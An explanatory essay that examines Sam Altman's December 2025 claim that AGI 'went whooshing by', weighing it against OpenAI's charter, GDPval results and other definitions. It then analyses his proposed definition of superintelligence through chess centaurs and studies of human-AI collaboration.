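# Sam Altman's December 2025 claim that AGI "went whooshing by" and his definition of superintelligence

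## What did Altman say, and what led up to it?

In December 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence on the Big Technology Podcast. AGI means, roughly, AI with broad, human-level ability. Altman proposed that people agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", with no clear moment of arrival and without changing the world very much so far. He also offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence, the usual word for AI that surpasses the best humans. Under his definition, a system is superintelligent when it can do a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes both statements.

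Altman was president of Y Combinator, a programme for young start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory in 2015, according to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). OpenAI is best known for ChatGPT, but its stated purpose is AGI. Its April 2018 charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must act largely by itself and do better than people at most of the work that earns money.

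The interviewer was Alex Kantrowitz, a business journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology and hosts its podcast. They met on 16 December in the studio at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and the episode came out on 18 December. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, described the building as "in a heightened state of alert". Google had launched Gemini 3 on 18 November, and Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December, according to Business Chief's *Why Has Sam Altman Declared Code Red Over Google's Gemini 3?* Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*, explained that the code red was an eight-week order to redouble work on OpenAI's own products and postpone other projects, such as advertising. Altman played it down in the interview and said he expected to call one or two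 a year.

AGI took up only a few minutes of the conversation. Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2025) runs for about an hour and is mostly about competition, products and how OpenAI will pay for some $1.4 trillion of infrastructure. With ten minutes left, Kantrowitz suggested a lightning round for his remaining questions. He reached AGI at about 54:05, right after asking whether OpenAI would go public. Altman was therefore talking fast, and it is not clear whether he had worked out his definition beforehand.

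### The exchange about AGI

Kantrowitz began with a remark Altman had made in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-5. In This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), Altman told the comedian Theo Von that "GPT-5 is smarter than us in almost every way". Kantrowitz said he had thought that was the definition of AGI. He asked whether GPT-5 was AGI and, if not, whether the term had become somewhat meaningless.

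Kantrowitz left out the second half of Altman's July remark. "And yet, here we are," Altman had told Von. He added that there was still something very different about what humans can do and what they care about, though he would not promise that this would last. He had already noticed that a machine could seem smarter than people while the world looked much the same, and he was still dealing with that puzzle in December.

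Altman began his answer to Kantrowitz by saying that the models were clearly extremely smart in terms of "raw horsepower". He mentioned the testimony of experts, GDPval, and the IQ-style scores then going around for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model (147, 144 or 151, depending on whose test was used). GDPval is OpenAI's test that compares AI output with professionals' work on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. He then said the models lacked an ability that toddlers have. A model that fails at a task today cannot notice the failure, learn the skill, and get the task right when the user returns tomorrow. Altman called this ability continuous learning (continual learning is the more common term) and thought it was an important part of what OpenAI still had to build.

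Altman asked himself whether most people would still count a system as AGI if it could not learn continually, and he answered mainly by describing other people's opinions. He said that a lot of people would call current models AGI already, and that almost everyone would call them very AGI-like if they could also learn continually. Even without continual learning, perhaps most of the world would end up saying "okay, fine", because the models do most of the knowledge tasks that matter or because they have begun to make small scientific discoveries. He concluded that the term AGI is "very under-defined", even if everyone finds it hard to stop using it. Hiner highlights that phrase in *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*.

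He came to the line that made the headlines only after this. He said the industry had got it wrong with AGI because "we never defined that", and now everyone was focused on superintelligence. He proposed that "we agree" that AGI "went whooshing by". Its effects had been modest so far, he added, though they would be larger in the long run, "but okay, fine, we built AGIs". He described a "fuzzy period" in which people disagree about whether AGI exists and more and more of them come to think it does, after which they ask what comes next. His answer was the definition of superintelligence, which he explained by comparison with chess, where human help once improved a computer's play and later made it worse. He thought superintelligence was "a long way off" and said he would love to have a cleaner definition this time.

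"We built AGIs" is a much weaker claim in context than on its own, where it would be a remarkable announcement from the head of a company founded to build AGI. The sentence containing it begins with a proposal to agree on something, and people usually need to agree in this way on conventions, such as where a border runs, when the facts don't settle the matter. Altman also repeats the phrase "okay, fine", which he had used a moment earlier to voice what most of the world might say once it tired of the argument, and he seems to be speaking in that voice again. Immediately afterwards, he describes a period in which people still disagree. Windows Central printed a full stop after "we built AGIs" and began a new sentence with "At some point", but Altman may just as well have meant "we built AGIs at some point", which is vaguer about the date and sounds even more offhand.

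Altman did assert outright that the models were extremely smart, that they could not learn continually and that the word AGI was badly defined. He conceded that others may reasonably say AGI has arrived, and proposed that everybody accept that concession, stop arguing and define the next term properly. Presumably he would not have conceded this if he had thought the models were nowhere near AGI. Still, he did not plainly say in these few minutes that he believed OpenAI had built AGI by December 2025.

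One of his assertions is hard to accept as it stands, because OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter, which Altman did not mention in his answer. The most charitable reading is that "we" meant the whole field, which never settled on one definition, or that the charter's wording had not helped anyone decide the cases now in dispute.

### Why AGI might change so little

Earlier in the Big Technology Podcast episode, Altman had given his reason for expecting a quiet arrival. Kantrowitz had asked what would happen to all the new data centres if the models stopped improving. Altman was confident that they would keep improving, but said that even a model frozen at the level of GPT-5.2 would go on to create far more value than anyone had yet got out of it. He said the models can do much more than people use them for, and called this unused ability an "overhang".

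Altman said people at OpenAI used to sort possible futures into a two-by-two grid, by whether powerful AI would come soon or late and whether its abilities would then climb slowly or fast (a slow or fast "takeoff"). He now saw a third dimension, the size of the overhang. He said he had not thought hard about it before and must have assumed it would stay small, because the world would quickly find uses for a valuable model. Now he expected it to be massive in most of the world. Some programmers had become much more productive, but most people were still asking ChatGPT the sort of thing they had asked in the days of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

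Kantrowitz asked why, if the models are so capable, many businesses report no return on their investment in them. Altman replied that this did not match what he heard from companies, some of which told him they would pay ten times the price. He blamed habit for the slow uptake. He said that anyone who believes the GDPval result, in which GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional about seven times in ten, should be using it constantly, yet people still ask the junior analyst to make the slides. He admitted that he still ran his own working day much as before.

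This evidence is thin, since it consists of customers' remarks, OpenAI's own test and one man's habits. Altman also had a motive, because a large stock of unused ability would reassure anyone who worries that OpenAI is building too much. But the idea matters to the argument about AGI. If new abilities take years to spread, an unchanged daily life is poor evidence that AGI has not arrived. It is also no evidence that AGI has arrived, so Altman has no visible change in the world to point to in support of his proposal. OpenAI once expected the world to have changed a great deal by the time AGI came. It wrote in its 2018 charter that AI would have "broad societal impact before AGI".

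### Earlier versions of the idea

Altman had complained about the term AGI for some time. At one earlier appearance, he said that ten years before, "a lot of people" would have taken systems like GPT-4 or GPT-5 for AGI, while people now thought of them as a nice little chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*. In October 2024, at OpenAI's developer conference, his colleague Kevin Weil asked him how close AGI was. Altman answered, in audio published by the podcast Latent Space, that OpenAI was trying to stop using the word because it had become "so overloaded". The company instead used a scale of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. He placed OpenAI's model of the time, o1, at the second level and guessed that most of his audience would not consider even the third to be AGI. In January 2025 he told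 Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that one could find people who would apply it to any of the five levels, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. The December definition was therefore at least his second attempt to replace an unhelpful word with something firmer, and he did not mention the levels in the AGI passage.

Altman was playing down the importance of AGI at least as early as December 2024, when he told the New York Times's DealBook Summit that it would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". He said the world would go on in mostly the same way, things would grow faster, and there would be "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. Heath observed in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to call superintelligence what they used to call AGI. He found the change convenient, because OpenAI's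 contract with Microsoft gave it a way out of sharing profits once it declared AGI. The two companies revised their arrangements in October 2025, so his point about motive does not automatically apply to the December 2025 interview. His point about relabelling still does, because Altman again treated AGI as a modest event and attributed the large consequences to superintelligence.

Altman was not yet ready to say that AGI had come. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he tried to calm online rumours in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly achieved it. In June he wrote more freely in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog that begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He asked readers to compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years had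 actually been like. He explained the lack of drama by saying that progress follows one smooth curve, which looks vertical to those looking ahead and flat to those looking back, and that people soon treat each new wonder as routine. This differs from the overhang, his explanation in the December interview, which is that people have hardly begun to use what AI can do for them.

Altman had discussed two of the jobs in his definition of superintelligence months earlier. When Von asked him about an AI president on This Past Weekend in July 2025, Altman said he did not know everything the presidency takes, and talked about his own job instead. He said an AI chief executive of OpenAI "should be possible someday", and maybe not even that far off, because it could talk to every employee and every user, which he could not. His December definition included both jobs, added running a laboratory, and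 raised the standard from doing the job to doing it better than any person with AI help.

Altman first used the phrase about the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation convinces people that it is human. Passing it was once among OpenAI's longer-term goals, according to a New Yorker profile of Altman that Gruber (2023) quoted. At the October 2024 conference, Altman recalled that he had always thought of the test as a very clear milestone, but there had been a "fuzzy period", the test had gone whooshing by and no one had cared. He expected the same of AGI, and thought most people looking back would not agree on when it had happened. Windows Central recalled another forecast from 2024, in which he predicted AGI in five years and said it would whoosh by with surprisingly little effect on society. OpenAI used the phrase again in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published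 on 6 November 2025, six weeks before the Kantrowitz interview. The company wrote that many of its people found it strange "how much daily life just kept going" when "the popular conception of the Turing test went whooshing by".

In December, Altman described AGI in words he had been using about the Turing test for more than a year. The two cases differ in how well they can be checked. Anyone who doubts that a machine can pass the Turing test can run it again with a judge, and even if people dispute the rules (OpenAI was careful to write of the "popular conception"), they know what sort of result would count. By Altman's own account, people had not agreed on what would count as AGI, so they can't go back and check when it went by.

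## Had AGI already been built by December 2025?

Everyone could have accepted Altman's proposal to agree that AGI had gone by and still have been wrong. Several written definitions of AGI already existed when he spoke, and anyone can compare the models of December 2025 with them. His claim fails under the definition in OpenAI's charter and under a more detailed one based on human psychology. It is much more plausible if AGI only has to be general, not very capable, but under that definition AGI had arrived years earlier.

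### The charter definition and GDPval

The charter requires autonomy and better-than-human performance at most paid work. GDPval, which Altman cited in the interview, was the nearest thing OpenAI had to a measurement of either. It covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. For each task, the model produces a real piece of work, such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or an urgent-care schedule, and expert judges compare it with a professional's version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. GPT-5, released four months earlier, won or tied 38.8%. GPT-5.2 also worked more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, at under 1% of the cost.

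"Wins or ties" is a generous measure here, because a system that ties with people does not outperform them. GPT-5.2 Thinking won outright in 49.8% of comparisons, up from 35.5% for GPT-5, so more than half of the increase in the wins-or-ties rate came from extra ties. Still, it is fair to say that OpenAI's best model beat professionals more often than not on these tasks. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro won outright in 60.0% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2 Thinking won 61.0% in a version of the scoring without ties.

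GDPval's tasks are well specified, which means that somebody has already worked out what is needed and written it down. As part of the job, an accountant also has to find out which spreadsheet the client needs, chase the missing figures, notice when the request makes no sense and answer for the result months later. A high score on GDPval is no evidence that a model can do any of this. OpenAI itself concluded that GPT-5.2 could help with professional work "when paired with human oversight", and it told users to double-check anything critical. A system that needs people to specify its tasks and check its output is not highly autonomous.

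In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded only 55.6% of the time on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can change a body of code to solve a realistic engineering problem, even though programming was one of the things these models did best. GDPval also covers only knowledge work, which leaves out jobs such as nursing, cooking and laying pipes. Even nine months later, when OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concluded that the public evidence did not yet show that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work. By the charter definition, then, OpenAI had not built AGI by December 2025, and I see no reading of GDPval that changes this.

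The charter definition may be a bad one, but that is no reason to think that GPT-5.2 met it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, criticises the definition in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement. She also asks, reasonably, why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all.

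### A score for ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a standard that does not refer to the labour market. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential psychological account of the parts of human intelligence. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

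GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, which is fast progress for two and a half years but still far from 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores in October 2025, before GPT-5.2 existed, and the newer model might well have scored higher on reasoning or vision.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience. A system with a zero there cannot score above 90%, and even 90% would overstate its ability, because a person who knew a great deal and reasoned superbly but could form no new memories would struggle to hold most jobs. The equal weights and the use of a theory of human minds to grade machines are both open to dispute. But the zero does not depend on the weights, and it concerns the same ability that Altman told Kantrowitz the models lacked.

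### Continual learning

A language model of 2025 could not learn from one day to the next, as Altman's toddler does, because its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same between conversations after release. The model will usually take account of a user's correction for as long as it stays in the text the model is working from, but the correction does not change the weights.

Developers work around this by letting the model keep notes, which the software shows it again later. By September 2026 the workaround had become surprisingly good. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, who also co-founded OpenAI, recalled that two years earlier people would have said models needed to take in extremely long texts at once, but shorter texts and a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". He regards whether memory has to be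 in the weights as a detail. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs.

This is partly right. Altman's December complaint was about behaviour, and a model that writes down a correction and reads it later can often avoid repeating its mistake. But notes can only hold what someone can put into words, and they only help a model that can do the task once told how. A toddler who pours milk better on the second day has become more skilled at pouring, which is different from following better instructions.

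How far models had come by late 2026 therefore depends partly on what counts as learning. In April 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was "no longer that far away" from a model that knows all of a user's context, which implies that the company was not there yet (The AI Corner, *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*). In September 2026 Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, still counted learning among the weaknesses of current models. Notes had become a useful substitute for part of the missing ability. By Altman's own account, models clearly lacked that ability in December 2025.

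### The case that AGI had arrived

The strongest case for Altman's claim starts from the premise that AGI doesn't have to excel at everything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people now use the term for what he would call superintelligence, or for something like consciousness. He considers a system's generality separate from its intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here because the models of that time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

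Agüera y Arcas's reason is that a model must learn grammar and a great deal about the world to predict the next word well, and users can then give it an open-ended range of tasks. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He accepts that language and reasoning can be separate in people, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still play chess, but he sees no clear line between the two in a language model.

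I find this persuasive about generality, but it makes AGI a much smaller achievement than the one OpenAI set out to build, and it puts AGI's arrival in 2023 or before. It would also explain why that arrival changed so little, without assuming an overhang of unused ability, because a barely articulate system can be perfectly general and still not be very useful.

In an early 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen and colleagues made the more ambitious argument that current language models are generally intelligent by any standard we would fairly apply to a person. They argued that critics who demand expertise in every field or freedom from silly mistakes are setting a standard that no person meets, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

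### The case that it had not

Most of the published criticism dates from September 2026 and concerns Astra, but it applies more strongly to the weaker models of December 2025. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

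Chen and colleagues reply to half of this argument by noting that no individual matches all human cognitive capabilities either, which makes Walsh's standard look too high. His example of the eight-year-old is harder to answer. Experts differ in what they know, but nearly every child can learn a new skill and keep it. The fact that most people can't do quantum mechanics doesn't excuse a model that lacks this ability. The dispute is over whether excellence at things almost nobody can do makes up for lacking an ability almost everyone has. It sometimes can under a job-by-job standard such as the charter's, but I don't see how it could under a standard of human-like breadth.

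Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to the way the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than we are, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. A machine that learns much better than people do is well beyond human level, so this is a strange condition for AGI, though Bach may be right about what intelligence ought to look like. Ben Goertzel, who helped promote the term AGI long before the large companies adopted it, said that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But a system could fail to outdo Goertzel and still be as intelligent as most people. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) also reported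 that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about creativity.

Johnson's objection is different, because she does not think anyone can settle the matter either way. She told Information Age that there is no stable definition or measure to judge Astra against, and that a high score on a test establishes only strong performance on that test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark on which Astra did very well, called the model "meaningful progress" towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

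### What OpenAI's leaders said next

Within weeks of the Kantrowitz interview, Altman went further, saying in the Forbes profile *The Alchemist of AI* (2026) that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he withdrew the claim, telling the magazine, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." He added that reaching AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a news post, includes both remarks. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's long-standing partner Microsoft, disagreed that OpenAI had basically built AGI.

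In July, Altman said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that he thought AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙). In August, he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggested that same month that society may already have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it, according to the summary of his conversation with Theo Jaffee (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*).

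Astra followed on 3 September. Fried reported that at the press briefing Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He expected that in a couple of years people would date AGI to "about this time", perhaps to this model, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) compared these remarks with the charter definition and described Astra's new ability to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, and to carry out tasks with many steps. This ability, which Brockman also singled out, bears directly on the word "autonomous" in the charter and is a fair reason to date AGI to Astra rather than GPT-5.2. Altman instead emphasized invention, telling customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent things "in a way that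 matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

These statements do not fit well with "we built AGIs" if Altman meant that literally. Someone who believed in December 2025 that his company had already built AGI would be unlikely to say two months later that it still needed a lot of breakthroughs, or in August that he expected a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. He might have raised his standard for AGI, but he never said so. The statements fit much better if in December he was agreeing to let others use the word. Brockman's position is easier to reconcile with the December claim, since nine months may fall within "about this time", but he thinks AGI will probably turn out to date from Astra, so he does not think it had clearly arrived by the end of 2025.

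### The Microsoft clause

For years OpenAI could not talk about reaching AGI so casually, because declaring it would have affected the company's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. A declaration could therefore have cut off Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, from OpenAI's most valuable technology.

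The terms of October 2025 greatly weakened this argument. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those that came after AGI. OpenAI would, however, keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. These terms were in force when Altman spoke to Kantrowitz, so OpenAI stood to gain from a verified declaration, which his podcast remark was not. If Altman had believed he could convince the panel, he would have had a good financial reason to try.

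The companies revised the terms again in 2026. When a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). So by September 2026 Brockman could announce an AGI era without any contractual effect, and nobody was responsible for checking the claim.

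### Marketing and vagueness

Siegler wrote that because nobody had ever agreed on a definition of AGI, Brockman was treating it as the marketing term it had become, and there was no downside to using it to sell a product. He found this flippant, and blamed OpenAI for much of the weight the term had carried in the first place. Information Age reported that Altman himself had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast released on 1 September, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Two days later, his co-founder Brockman ended a product briefing with the term. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

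None of this proves the claim false, since people can advertise things that are true. The best reply to Siegler is that a vague threshold can be crossed without a date. Children become adults, though no one can name the day it happens except in the legal sense. Bauschard gives the example of the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without every feature of today's phones, and people could see that beginning properly only afterwards. He reads Brockman's line as a historical claim of this sort. On this view, Altman's "whooshing by" is what one should expect, and it is a mistake to demand a clear moment. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a point in time that everyone would agree on, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

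I think the reply is right about dates, and Siegler partly accepts it, since he too doubts that there will ever be a single moment. But it helps Altman less than it seems to. People broadly agree on what changes as a child grows up and are unsure only where to draw the line for adulthood, whereas with AGI they also disagree about what to measure: Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of things a model can attempt, the charter definition is based on paid work done independently, and Hendrycks and colleagues count learning and memory along with other abilities. GPT-5.2 was far past the line on the first measure and well short of it on the other two, and these will still be different measures when people look back from 2030.

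## What would a system have to do to meet Altman's definition of superintelligence?

Altman wanted superintelligence to have a clearer definition than AGI ever got. Under his proposed definition, a system would have to run the United States, a major company or a very large laboratory better than any person could with the help of AI. The definition is unusual because it compares the system with people who have that help. People mostly do better with AI than without it, so a system could outperform every unaided politician and executive and still not qualify.

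Altman listed the three jobs without an "and" or an "or", so he may have meant that a system must do all of them or that any one would be enough. If one is enough, a system could qualify by running laboratories very well, even if it couldn't persuade voters. Requiring all three fits better with the usual idea of superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best humans in general. Altman also didn't say who would judge what counts as a better job, or after how many years. Nor did he say which AI the person may use, and whether any system could pass depends on that.

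### The comparison with chess

Altman explained his standard by recalling the history of chess. First, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. For a time afterward, a human and an AI together were better than the AI alone. Later, Altman said, "the person was just making it worse", because the human did not understand the AI's play.

Altman is right about Deep Blue, which lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, and each man had a computer to help him. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The machines did the calculating for both men, so Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation.

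The evidence that a person could improve on a strong computer comes mainly from "freestyle" tournaments, which people could enter with any mixture of players and machines. In the 2005 event that Kasparov describes, teams of humans and computers dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for getting the machines to look deeply into a position.

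*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* tested this by using a later chess program, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves in eight freestyle events from 2005 to 2008 and in computer-only games from the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched the program's choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams' advantage may therefore have been smaller than Kasparov's account suggests, although this method can underrate them because the program marks down any good human idea that it fails to find.

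The claim that people went on to make the computer worse is harder to confirm. A human-led team still won a two-month freestyle event in 2014, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). In 2017 a computer entry won another large freestyle event, and the best human-computer team came third. Correspondence chess, in which players may also use computers, offers a longer record. Edwards (2023) wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* just after winning the 32nd world championship. He wrote that as late as 2017 he could still win with ideas the programs had missed, such as an opening move he had prepared before he met the Russian champion. Then neural-network programs arrived, and strong events began to end with every game drawn. Edwards took his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error.

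The draws suggest that people have almost nothing left to add. They don't show that people make the computer's play worse, because a player with nothing to add can play the computer's move. Altman is therefore right that people's contribution shrank, but his claim that they eventually made the play worse goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

### The test as a formula

The same problem appears when one writes the definition down. For a given job, let S be the score of the system working alone, and let H(p, A) be the score of a person p who does the job with the help of an AI called A. The system meets the definition in that job if

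S > H(p, A) for every person p.

The system alone must score higher than the best AI-assisted person. Suppose somebody could mark chief executives out of 100. If the best assisted person scores 90, the system must score above 90 to pass.

If the person may use the same system, she can ask it what to do every time, do it, and also score 95. The system fails because it only ties with her. A better system would fail too, because she would copy that one as well. If "any person can" refers to the best use somebody could make of the system, and following its advice takes no time, then no system could ever meet the definition.

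One could avoid this by giving the person a weaker AI, perhaps the best one on sale before the new system came out. But then the system may meet the definition only temporarily. For example, it might score 95 on the day of its release, against 90 for the best person using the older AI. A month later, when everyone has the new system, the best person might score 96 by copying its answers and correcting one mistake. Strangely, the definition would then imply that the system had stopped being superintelligent even though it hadn't changed.

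Altman's remarks about chess suggest that he was thinking of how people actually behave. A real chief executive reads the system's recommendation, finds it odd, waits a day, changes two points and ends up with 92. On this reading, the system passes if people's overrides, delays and misunderstandings do more harm than their corrections do good. Researchers can measure this, at least for easier jobs than the presidency.

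### When people help and when they get in the way

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments with the same set-up and opposite results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

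The hotel-review program did its job better than the average AI-assisted person, but nobody would call it superintelligent. So ordinary software can outperform people who have AI help, the pattern Altman took from chess. His definition is demanding because of the jobs he chose and because the system must beat the best person, whereas experiments like these usually report averages.

The two experiments come from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores (with a small correction for small samples). People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.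 The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were stronger than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

These figures are dated, since most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling results from 420 papers. They again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The experiments also differ enormously from one another, so neither average predicts much about a particular job.

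A randomised trial from June 2026 shows more clearly that people can fail to use some of what an AI offers them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors written descriptions of difficult kidney cases and let them name up to three diagnoses for each. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

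As a group, the doctors could have gained about 20 points by copying GPT-5's answers. On 178 occasions a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and the doctors switched to the right answer on only 85 of them. When a doctor's first answer was right and GPT-5's was wrong, the doctor changed to a wrong answer in only one of 69 cases. The AI group didn't take noticeably longer. The doctors missed that gain because they didn't believe GPT-5 when it was right. This is very close to what Altman described, although the cases were tidier than real patients and the best doctor in the group may have done much better than the average.

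Checking an AI's work after the fact may not help much either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a medical system named g-AMIE, which did better than the clinicians in the comparison groups at diagnosis and at planning treatment. A physician's later review did not reliably improve the system's diagnosis, and independent evaluators thought the reviewers had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The reviewers had no special training in this work, so practice might improve the result.

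People add something when they know things the AI doesn't, or at least make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat groups made up of only one or the other, because their errors partly cancelled out. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also compared AIs that were each right 66% of the time, and found that people using an AI were more likely to do better than either would alone when the AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

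Learning may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their answers were right. Most of the experiments didn't give participants this feedback. If its absence explains why people did so badly, the averages underrate what an experienced person can do with AI, which matters because Altman's definition is about the best person. But presidents get feedback late, and it is mixed up with the effects of other events, so they would find it hard to learn when to overrule an AI.

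### President, chief executive, head of a laboratory

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays the essayist Gwern's forecast that no human-machine team would stay useful for more than ten years, because the human would soon be only a liability. One commenter doubted that games with limited moves and full information tell us much about the rest of life. Gwern replied that, if so, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have written books that generalised from them. That is a fair point against Kasparov and Cowen, but the commenter's doubt also applies to Altman's comparison with chess, a game in which the winner is clear.

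The presidency would be the hardest job to test. Voters disagree about what a president should achieve, and nobody can run the same four years again with a different president. Researchers could give a system and some AI-assisted former officials the same papers from a past crisis and ask judges to grade their decisions blind, but the system's training data would probably include how the crisis turned out. A president's authority also comes from an election. If part of the job is to be someone whom the voters chose and can remove, a system can't do it under present law, however wise its decisions are. Without that part, the test would measure how well a system can advise a president.

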